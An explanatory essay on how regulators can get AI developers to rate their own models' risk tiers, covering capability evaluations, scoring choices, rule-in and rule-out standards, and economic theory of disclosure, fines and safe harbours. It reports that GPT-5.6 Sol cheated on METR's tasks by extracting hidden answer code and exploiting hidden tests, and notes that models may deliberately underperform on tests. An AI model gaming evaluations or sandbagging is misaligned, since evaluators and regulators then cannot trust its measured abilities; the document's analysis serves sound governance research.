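# How regulators get AI developers to rate the risk tier of their own models

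## How an AI model is placed in a risk tier

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. They use the results to rate each model, placing it in one of several graded risk tiers that have duties or safeguards attached. The tiers are usually set out in a safety framework, a document that the developer writes and publishes. It describes what a model must be able to do to enter each tier (the capability threshold) and what the company will then do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published one. Regulators have started to build on the practice. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly called for risk tiers, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*,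 a memo from a meeting of specialists convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

A regulator that wants to know a model's tier mostly has to ask the developer. The developer often has the model for months before anyone outside can use it. It also has test results for versions it never releases, and it decides when to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation into how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff learned of three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that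 METR had found most informative, as the opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

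Developers have the expertise as well as the evidence. Caputo and colleagues think this makes them well suited to managing risk, but also expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, especially on the most capable systems, which carry the most risk.

"Elicitation" has two meanings here. Capability elicitation is testers trying to get a model to show the most it can do. In economics, elicitation means getting information from a person or firm that might prefer to keep it, which in this case means getting a developer to report what it knows. METR did both when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It ran the model on software tasks and collected OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). Either kind of elicitation can fail without the other, because a developer can be candid about a model it tested badly or withhold the results of good tests.

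### From a danger to a set of tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarizes the usual procedure in four steps: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action if it can. These steps contain smaller ones, and the developer has a choice to make at nearly all of them.

Placing a model in a risk tier starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm with the model, and by which steps. Developers usually draw it up with outside specialists, using historical cases and projections of what models will be able to do, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on its own members' testing practices. The developer chooses which dangers to include, and any it leaves out go untested and therefore unrated. Barnett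 and Thiergart believe a developer might be able to justify its list for misuse, since testers only have to anticipate what human attackers would think of, although that is still hard when the attacker is a state. They see no such justification for a model acting on its own, because it may find ways to cause harm that no human considered.

Next the developer identifies the capability that the threat depends on, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck. If specialists believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, the developer tests whether a model can coach a novice through laboratory protocols. Choosing the wrong bottleneck gives false reassurance, because a model may fail every test of devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. There may also be more than one route to a threat. *Deriving Capability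 Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, treats each threat as achievable through several combinations of capabilities, and counts a model as posing the risk if it has all the capabilities in any one combination.

A typical threshold describes a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company that wrote the threshold also decides how much help is significant and what counts as a basic background. Anthropic's framework, for instance, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR's November investigation, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed it (quoted in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At the time, Anthropic had only promised to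 publish its own reading.

With the wording settled, the developer chooses its tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds, which rise in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one on standard benchmarks. If the new model is weaker than one that the developer already judged safe, the matter can end there.
- A bottleneck assessment tests the specific skill that specialists have singled out, often against the scores of human experts.
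- A threat simulation has people act out a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often the people with the model succeed.

A developer can use the simpler comparison if it believes its model is far from any threshold, and the Forum accepts this for models that improve only modestly on an earlier one. But several modest gains can add up to a large one. Setting in advance how much improvement or elapsed time triggers a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems, gives some protection against this.

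A model's grade can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long aSkilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee adds that the tasks behind the figure are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. OpenAI got much lower results when it measured its coding agents on research tasks at the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts their estimated success rate in October at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a threshold required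 a model to complete half of the research and engineering tasks that take a skilled person four hours, Opus 4.6 would meet it on METR's suite, while OpenAI's newer agents would fall short on OpenAI's tasks.

METR has since widened its own suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November, and some of the added tasks call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

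### How hard the testers try

A model's test score depends on how much help testers give it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the common techniques. Testers can write prompts that break a task into parts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, wrap the model in a program that has it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

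Testing that falls short of this is called under-elicitation. It can underestimate a model's abilities but not overstate them, because a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right prompt. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat capability tests as lower bounds. Barnett and Thiergart object that, in practice, developers treat the results as upper bounds and infer that a model is safe to deploy if testers could not get it to do the task.

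For misuse, the Frontier Model Forum says testers should put in enough effort to match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their money and skill. This standard leads developers to keep "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing only, because ordinary safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as inability. They may also train these versions further in the dangerous subject. Since prompting methods and tools get better in the months after a release, developers also leave room for improvement and may give a test result an expiry date. The developer still decides which attacker to imagine, which tools to supply, which snapshot of the model to test and when to stop.

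When the worry is a model acting on its own, testers have no attacker to match. They would need to come close to the limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently show that they had, particularly if the model deliberately underperforms. A developer that wants a low rating can therefore end its efforts to raise the score early, without falsifying anything, and a regulator could not tell from the score alone.

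### Turning scores into a grade

The scoring protocol can determine a model's risk tier even when everyone agrees on the tasks. Suppose a developer's framework puts a model in the higher tier if it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves each task with probability 0.1 on any single attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 10% of the set. If the testers allow ten attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected share is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same model would be expected to miss the 50% threshold with six attempts per task (47%) and pass it with seven (52%).

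The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. An attacker who can tell immediately whether a break-in worked can easily try again, so ten attempts may be too few to represent that attacker. Someone growing a pathogen may lose weeks to each failure. The average success rate can also mislead, because a model that always solves one tenth of the tasks and never solves the others also averages 0.1. Giving that model ten attempts yields the same 10% as giving it one.

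Irregular proposes a general method for turning scores into a single level. Testers fix a cut-off success rate in advance, run every task several times and plot the success rate against task difficulty. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to the cut-off. Irregular gives 10% as an example cut-off, while METR's headline figure uses 50%. On the same data, the model in the made-up case would reach the level of those hacking tasks with Irregular's example cut-off but fall well short of it with METR's.

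METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could support several grades for the same model, because the estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

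| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that the suite measures reliably |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is more than twenty times as large. Each way of counting can be defended. A program that passes its tests by reading the answers is worthless as software, which is a reason to count those runs as failures. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is what a cyber threshold is about, so a tester concerned about that danger might not want to discard the evidence. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust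 measurement.

Even without cheating, time horizons are imprecise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and without tasks that a model fails, there is little to set an upper bound on its ability. The horizons also depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure, but rating a model requires that model's figure.

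A stricter standard of reliability would make measurement even harder. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% are broken, no model can score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

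### Judgement, the tier and its duties

Test scores seldom settle which tier a model belongs in, so people have to judge. METR, an outside body, failed to get a usable measurement of Sol but still said it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the top tier for that danger in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

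Inside a company, staff and the specialists they consult make the same kind of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding a safety margin where direct evidence is limited, separating the people who assess a model from those who build it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision. The developer again decides how wide the margin is and who makes the final decision.

The tier then determines what the developer must do. Some frameworks require a set of safeguards or security measures based directly on the model's capability. Others call for a second assessment, before the company decides on release, of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so the developer must also rate its own safeguards. Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a model before training starts, at checkpoints during training, after the final adjustments, and again after release if new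 tools or new attackers change the risk.

### Ruling a danger in or out

Every step so far leaves some doubt, so a framework needs a rule for which tier a model enters when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule-in standard places a model in the higher tier only if the evidence shows that it has crossed the threshold, while a rule-out standard places it there unless the evidence shows that it has not. A precautionary rating is a higher rating that a developer gives only because it could not rule out the higher tier.

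The two standards can give different tiers for a wide range of test results. Suppose the set of hacking tasks in the made-up case has 40 tasks, and both standards require 95% confidence by the usual approximation. Testers could rule the model in only if it solved at least 26 tasks, and could rule it out only if it solved 14 or fewer. Any result from 15 to 25 would put the model in the lower tier if testers had to rule it in, but in the higher tier if they had to rule it out. The same can happen with Sol. If a tier began at a time horizon of 30 hours, METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours would not rule Sol in, and the interval, which reaches 40 hours, would not rule it out.

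The two standards also give developers different incentives to test. Under a rule-in standard, a lack of evidence keeps the rating low, so thorough testing can only hurt the company. Under a rule-out standard, the rating stays high until the developer produces evidence to lower it, which seems better for a regulator who depends on the company's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessments follow the rule-out logic in one respect. They use expert performance as a natural threshold "for ruling out risk". If a novice using the model does far worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck still holds. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk.

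However, a rule-out standard has a weakness, because confidence intervals account for chance in the sample of tasks but not for under-elicitation. A developer that tests a poorly equipped model on a thousand tasks will get a low score with a narrow interval, which can be mistaken for proof that the model is harmless. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to close this gap by making developers state and justify their assumptions about the list of threats, the proxy tasks and the elicitation, with third-party experts reviewing them. They want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. They concede that many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so their rule, applied strictly, would halt much work on models that may be harmless. Milder versions would halt less work but still lead to over-rating, with safeguards that make a model more expensive to run and less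 useful. Once tests are too easy to exclude anything, every new model lands in the higher tier and the rating no longer distinguishes between them.

### Training compute and revenue as proxies

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by using a quantity that is easier to measure. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and the European Union both use it to decide which models their rules cover, and California adds a test of company revenue. The developer can estimate compute before training begins and doesn't need to test the model to do so. Compute also predicts ability fairly well across models of the same kind, so Caputo and colleagues would use it, together with data and architecture, to assign a preliminary tier before training. A company could then protect the model against theft from the first day of training.

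Training compute is only a loose measure of danger. Caputo and colleagues name two exceptions to the forecasts: models that specialise in a field such as biology, and reasoning models, which improve by computing for longer when they answer. If good elicitation has the same effect as five to twenty times the training compute, as UK AISI's figure suggests, a model below a legal threshold can perform like another well above it. Progress can also come from sources other than training compute. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

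Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger, since it describes the company rather than the model. A legislature can use it to identify firms that can afford the paperwork, but a revenue threshold would exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Both proxies are better for deciding who has to produce a rating than for determining the rating itself.

### Tiers in units of harm

A capability threshold marks whether a model can do something harmful but doesn't measure how much harm to expect. Caputo and colleagues would prefer, where possible, to define tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of the same harms might both be unacceptable. With such estimates, a regulator could compare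 developers that now use different scales and gauge the total risk that society accepts from them. A company could also show how much each safeguard lowers the expected harm and choose the cheapest set that brings its model down a tier. Under the alternative described in the memo, the regulator prescribes the safeguards for each tier regardless of cost, which may be wiser while the science is young or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

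Cybersecurity is their most promising candidate. The field has a record of past attacks as a baseline and channels for reporting new ones, and small harms will probably appear before large ones. They find severity hard to estimate at all for loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its designers or users. In that case they would base tiers on representative scenarios, or on capabilities alone if scenarios also fail.

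A regulator using quantitative tiers would still depend on the developer's discretion. Estimating expected harm means combining a measure of the model's capability, which is as uncertain as the Sol figures, with guesses about how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Governments can make some of those guesses better than companies can. Still, an auditor can challenge a specific estimate, such as 5%, more easily than the word "significantly". Caputo and colleagues also insist that how much risk is acceptable is a political question, which companies are answering for themselves in the absence of regulation.

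One proposal for borderline cases is to add safety buffers, margins of error that keep a model from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers would be larger for higher tiers, where mistakes do the most harm. They would shrink as measurement improves, so a developer with better tests could claim a lower tier for a model closer to the threshold.

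## What economic theory predicts when a company rates its own risk

A higher tier usually costs the developer money, because the company may have to delay a release, add safeguards that make the model less useful, guard it more closely against theft or answer more questions from officials. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, who are a little safer. A developer that counts only its own costs and gains will therefore tend to rate a model lower than a regulator would. It seldom has to lie to do so, because it makes many of the choices behind the rating. The developer has the opposite bias when a high rating impresses customers and investors, or triggers rules that hurt rivals more than the developer.

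Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. How much a regulator can learn from a developer's self-rating depends first on whether the regulator can check anything the developer reports.

### Reports that the regulator cannot check

Part of every rating is opinion, because no document proves that testers tried hard enough or that a model would be little help to a novice. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information cheap talk can carry when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

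In the simplest version, a model's risk lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The developer sends a report to the regulator, which then chooses how strictly to treat the model. The regulator wants the strictness to equal the risk. The developer wants it to be 0.05 lower, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the strictness it wants and the strictness chosen.

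An exact self-reported risk figure is useless to the regulator. If the regulator believed the reports, a developer with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. The regulator would learn to add 0.05, the developer would start subtracting 0.10, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

A report of a broad tier can still carry some information, because a developer that understates its risk must then understate it by a lot. Suppose the regulator sets boundaries at one third and two thirds, and treats a "low" report as a risk of 0.17 and a "middle" report as 0.50, the midpoints of those tiers. The developer wants its model treated as if the risk were 0.05 lower than it is, and reports "low" if that preferred treatment is closer to 0.17 than to 0.50. It therefore reports "low" for any risk up to 0.38, under-rating models between 0.33 and 0.38. Once the regulator allows for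 this, it treats "low" and "middle" reports more strictly, and the developer's cut-off moves up again. The adjustments stop when the boundaries are near 0.53 and 0.87.

| Tier | True risk | Width | Regulator's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Middle | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.133 | 0.933 |

These boundaries hold because a developer whose true risk falls on one is indifferent between the two reports. With a true risk of 0.533, it wants a treatment of 0.483, which is halfway between 0.267 and 0.700. With a true risk of 0.867, it wants 0.817, which is halfway between 0.700 and 0.933. A developer just above a boundary prefers the higher report, and one just below it prefers the lower report.

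Dean (2017) derives the general formula in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. If the developer wants its risk to look lower by an amount *a*, each tier must be narrower than the one below it by 4*a*, which is 0.2 here. A fourth tier is impossible because the widths would have to be 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05. If *a* were only 0.01, there could be seven tiers. If it were 0.25 or more, every report would mean the same thing and the regulator would learn nothing.

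If a regulator relies on unsupported statements, and its interests differ from the developer's so much that those statements can distinguish only three tiers, it gains nothing from a five-tier scale. Low ratings will probably be the most common reports, and they are also the least informative. The low tier covers more than half of the range because developers want the regulator to believe their risk is low. A high rating is believable and precise because it goes against the developer's interest.

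Three tiers is the best case. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender picks its messages at random and the receiver ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most tiers if they could choose before the sender learns the truth. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in their proof that such tiered equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.) The model also assumes that the regulator knows the size and direction of the bias, that lying carries no penalty, and that the two sides never meet again. A developer that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a reputation to protect, which should make its reports somewhat more informative than the model implies.

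### Evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake

Unlike an opinion, a test result can be checked by an outsider, who can inspect the logs or repeat the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the study of such verifiable information as the other main approach in the theory. In this approach, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or write a label such as "at least six apples", but any label must be true. A sensible buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven", and assumes an unlabelled box is empty. So the seller can do no better than state the exact number.

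The same reasoning applies to a scale of five risk tiers with equal numbers of models in each. If the regulator treats silence as tier 3, the average, developers in tiers 1 and 2 will publish their results to get better treatment. The silent ones are now in tiers 3 to 5 and average 4, so those in tier 3 publish too. The average then rises to 4.5, so those in tier 4 publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only tier 5 silent, so the regulator can now treat silence as tier 5.

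*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a regulated firm and its regulator among its examples, and gives a short proof using a salesman and a buyer. The salesman can always reveal everything and get what his product is worth, so he never accepts less. A rational buyer pays the right price on average, so if no salesman gets less than his product is worth, none can get more. Each therefore gets exactly what he would have got by revealing everything. If this applied to AI, a regulator would not need to require disclosure. It would only need to ban false statements and be willing to assume the worst about anything missing.

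Unravelling depends on demanding conditions, and self-rating strains most of them:

- The regulator must be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A regulator who never learns that an unreleased model exists cannot hold silence about it against anyone.
- The regulator must be able to take everything in. If a salesman has *N* results and the buyer can absorb only *k* of them, Milgrom shows that the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. Imagine ten danger scores spread evenly at random from 0 to 100, and a report with room for three. The three lowest will average about 18, while all ten average 50. A regulator who knows there were ten will assume that the other seven are at least as bad as the worst of the three, so the report need not fool it, but it still loses the detail.
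- Disclosure must be cheap. Grossman limits his result to facts that cost next to nothing to state and verify, and contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the world's best with ulcers. Publishing a dangerous result can also help attackers or competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's findings. A developer with a good reason to keep quiet gives cover to one with a bad reason.
- The audience must be sceptical. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of buyers who always assume the product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose.

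Unravelling also requires the developer to have the information and the regulator to know that it does. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that unravelling stops when silence could mean that the firm never ran the test. Suppose half of the developers on the five-tier scale have tested their models and the regulator cannot tell which half. Developers who find themselves in tiers 1 to 3 publish their results. Those in tiers 4 and 5 stay silent, as does everyone who never tested, and this mixed group averages about 3.4. Even a developer in tier 4 therefore looks safer by staying silent than by publishing.

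Even a developer that discloses its test results can choose an uninformative test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who decide both which test to run and whether to reveal the result. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a social planner could make the market more informative by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that says its model is "below the threshold" is reporting a pass/fail result, which doesn't show how far below the threshold the model is.

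### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If developers stay silent about what they have found, a regulator could require them to disclose it. But this requirement can make testing less attractive. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) call this effect paradoxical, because a seller will choose not to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory.

Whether a developer tests its model can depend on how regulators classify untested models. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that its new model belongs in the upper tier, which would cost it 100 in safeguards and delay. A test that would determine the tier costs 2, and the developer must report the result. If untested models are placed in the lower tier, skipping the test costs nothing, while testing has an expected cost of 32 (2 plus 30% of 100), so the developer doesn't test. If untested models are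 placed in the upper tier, skipping the test costs 100 and testing still has an expected cost of 32, so testing saves the developer 68 on average.

If developers must disclose test results, testing is worthwhile only when the burden on an untested model exceeds 32. Treating an untested model as average may seem fairest, but it sets the burden at 30, just too low to encourage testing. Developers have more reason to test when they are free to hide a bad result. A developer that tests then expects a burden of 2 plus 30% of whatever burden silence carries, because it would keep quiet about an upper-tier result. This total is lower than the burden of skipping the test once the burden on silence exceeds about 2.9. Developers will therefore test, the regulator will realise that silence means a bad result, and the burden on silence will rise to 100. Under mandatory disclosure, silence means that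 nobody tested the model, so the regulator has less reason to treat it harshly.

It is less clear which rule is better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell find that either can be. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more, and good news at least comes out more often. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to requiring sellers to disclose, because sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information. He distinguishes information that raises the value of what is being sold from mere foreknowledge. Danger tests can provide the first kind, since a developer that finds a problem before release can add safeguards, so too much testing seems a smaller worry with AI than too little. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives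 the best possible outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. A developer that has watched its model throughout training is in that position, and will have a fair idea which tests it would rather not run.

One remedy is to require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government that could regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. For example, US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to measure how toxic the smoke is. Regulators would probably find tests of AI models harder to specify, because they become outdated much faster than tests of mattresses.

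A rule-out standard gets developers to test without prescribing how, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. Suppose a weaker test also costs 2 but detects an upper-tier model only half the time. The developer's expected cost falls from 32 to 17, because the weaker test is half as likely to show that the model belongs in the upper tier.

Developers also test for their own reasons. A company that sells a coding assistant wants to know how well the assistant finds security flaws, whatever a regulator does with the answer. Strategic ignorance should therefore be worst for tests with no commercial use, such as trying to get a model to help with a pathogen.

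### Fines, self-reporting and safe harbours

All of this changes if the regulator can catch and punish a false report. The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain against the expected punishment. Misreporting pays when

gain > probability of detection × fine.

If a developer saves 100 by rating its model low and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of 500 won't deter it, because the expected fine is only 50. The fine would have to exceed 1,000. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. At the same 10% chance, that would deter only misreporting that saves less than $100,000, which is probably far less than a delayed release costs a large developer.

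The probability of detection may also be very low for AI ratings, because the regulator has to find the error and then prove it. When a threshold depends on a phrase like "dramatic acceleration", a developer can defend a low rating as a difference of opinion. A penalty for knowingly misreporting gives developers another reason to avoid learning how risky their models are, unless failing to test is also an offence.

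Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add the possibility that offenders turn themselves in. Suppose the fine is 1,200 and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected fine is 120. A developer discovers after release that its model belongs in the higher tier, perhaps because users have found a better way to prompt it. If confessing costs the full 1,200, the developer will keep quiet. If the regulator charges only 115 to developers that come forward, confessing costs less than the expected fine of 120 for keeping quiet.

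The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence. A developer planning to under-rate on purpose now expects to pay 115 instead of 120, which is still more than the 100 it would gain. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages: the regulator saves the cost of catching offenders who report themselves, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The first matters more here because few people can test advanced models, and they could concentrate on the developers that have reported nothing.

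The discount works only if the reduced fine falls within a certain range, which in the example is between 100 and 120. If the regulator charged only 50, a developer could under-rate its model, earn the 100 and then confess at a profit. When the full fine is too low, no such range exists. With a full fine of 500 and an expected penalty of 50, developers would come forward only if the reduced fine were below 50. The regulator would then learn about more errors, but a fine that low would not deter deliberate misreporting.

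A safe harbour goes further and promises that a company will face no penalty, or no lawsuit, over information it reports in good faith. If it protects a developer that ran a test and found a danger, it makes testing more attractive. Suppose the upper tier costs a developer 100, of which 40 comes from legal exposure and 60 from safeguards. A safe harbour that removes the 40 lowers the expected cost of testing from 32 to 20 and leaves the safeguards in place. But if it also covers earlier false ratings, a developer can deliberately under-rate a model and later admit it without penalty, which makes under-rating profitable again. Good faith is therefore an essential condition, but it is hard to judge when the developer alone decided how hard to test.

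Liability for harm could partly replace fines. Where quality is too costly to verify but a breakdown is easy to see, Grossman finds that a seller will offer a full warranty, since buyers distrust anything less. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, because buyers who will be compensated don't need to know the risk. (If firms pay only when they were careless, disclosure matters as much as it does without liability.) Both arguments apply to buyers with a claim against a firm that can pay. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would not be the developer's customers, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

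### Making it worthwhile to report

Fines penalize companies for not reporting. A regulator can also make reporting less burdensome or more rewarding. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers share test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of their safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. Details of training runs and other commercially sensitive information would go only to governments.

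Confidentiality removes one innocent reason to withhold information, so it should bring the system closer to the conditions for unravelling. Under the proposal's reciprocity principle, only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. This gives a company a reason to join but not to disclose everything, because it could contribute only its most favourable results and still read everyone else's, unless someone checks what it left out. Kolt and colleagues also concede that it is not easy to separate safety information from commercial secrets, since a new technique for making a model safer can be both.

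They expect that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed. The strategic-ignorance results suggest that, for this to work, the duty should come with a minimum amount of testing or harsh treatment of untested models.

Someone still has to do the checking, and how the checkers are paid matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. A private regulator can invest in good detection methods, at a net cost of 1, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which it chose before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. In the most interesting case, they act safely if the regulator has invested in detection and recklessly if it hasn't.

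The table gives a private regulator's profit in that case if the government pays 3 per company (an example figure) and always finds out about a missed danger.

| The government pays | Good regulator | Bad regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only for catching unsafe behaviour (bounty) | −1 | 0 |
| Always, except after a missed danger (vigilant) | 2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good regulators deter the behaviour they would be paid to catch. They lose their investment, and the market fills with regulators who detect nothing. Under the vigilant scheme, a good regulator is still paid when it has nothing to report. Bova and colleagues also find that, under uncertainty, such a market balances lower risk against needless restrictions much better than direct government regulation does, provided the payments are not too generous. They would accept larger payments where an AI system could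 do great harm to outsiders.

The vigilant scheme needs a government that can recognise a missed danger, which takes much of the expertise that the private regulators were meant to supply. The model also simply matches companies with regulators, whereas in the proposal companies choose their own and may prefer lenient ones, a known problem with factory auditors.

### When a high rating pays

The cheap-talk model also applies when a developer wants to overstate risk. If it wants its AI model to look 0.05 riskier than it is, the tier boundaries move to about 0.13 and 0.47. The top tier becomes the widest, so a high rating carries the least information. A regulator that gets the direction of the bias wrong will therefore put the most trust in the least informative ratings.

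A developer may want a high rating because it suggests that the model is capable, which may impress customers, investors and potential recruits, and because announcing a dangerous model attracts attention. A high rating can also benefit the developer if it leads to rules that hurt competitors. Suppose the rating persuades lawmakers to impose duties that cost each developer 100, and a small competitor cannot afford them. If that competitor's customers are worth 150 to the company that issued the rating, the company gains 50 overall. But if the duties apply only to the model with the high rating, the company pays the 100 without gaining the competitor's customers.

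Developers should therefore over-rate their models most often where the upper tier brings publicity and few costly duties, and under-rate them most often where the duties are expensive. Investors and regulators both see a public rating, so a developer that plays down the danger to regulators also plays down its achievement to investors, and the incentives to over-rate and under-rate partly cancel out. In a confidential report to the government, a developer can play down the danger without making its model look less impressive to investors.

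Heavy fines can also push ratings up. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that its model belongs in the upper tier, and the fine for under-rating is 2,000, with a 50% chance of detection. Rating the model low costs 200 in expected fines, while rating it high costs 100, so the developer will choose the upper tier even though the lower one is four times as likely to be right. The regulator may want this precautionary rating under a rule-out standard, but under a rule-in standard it is over-rating.

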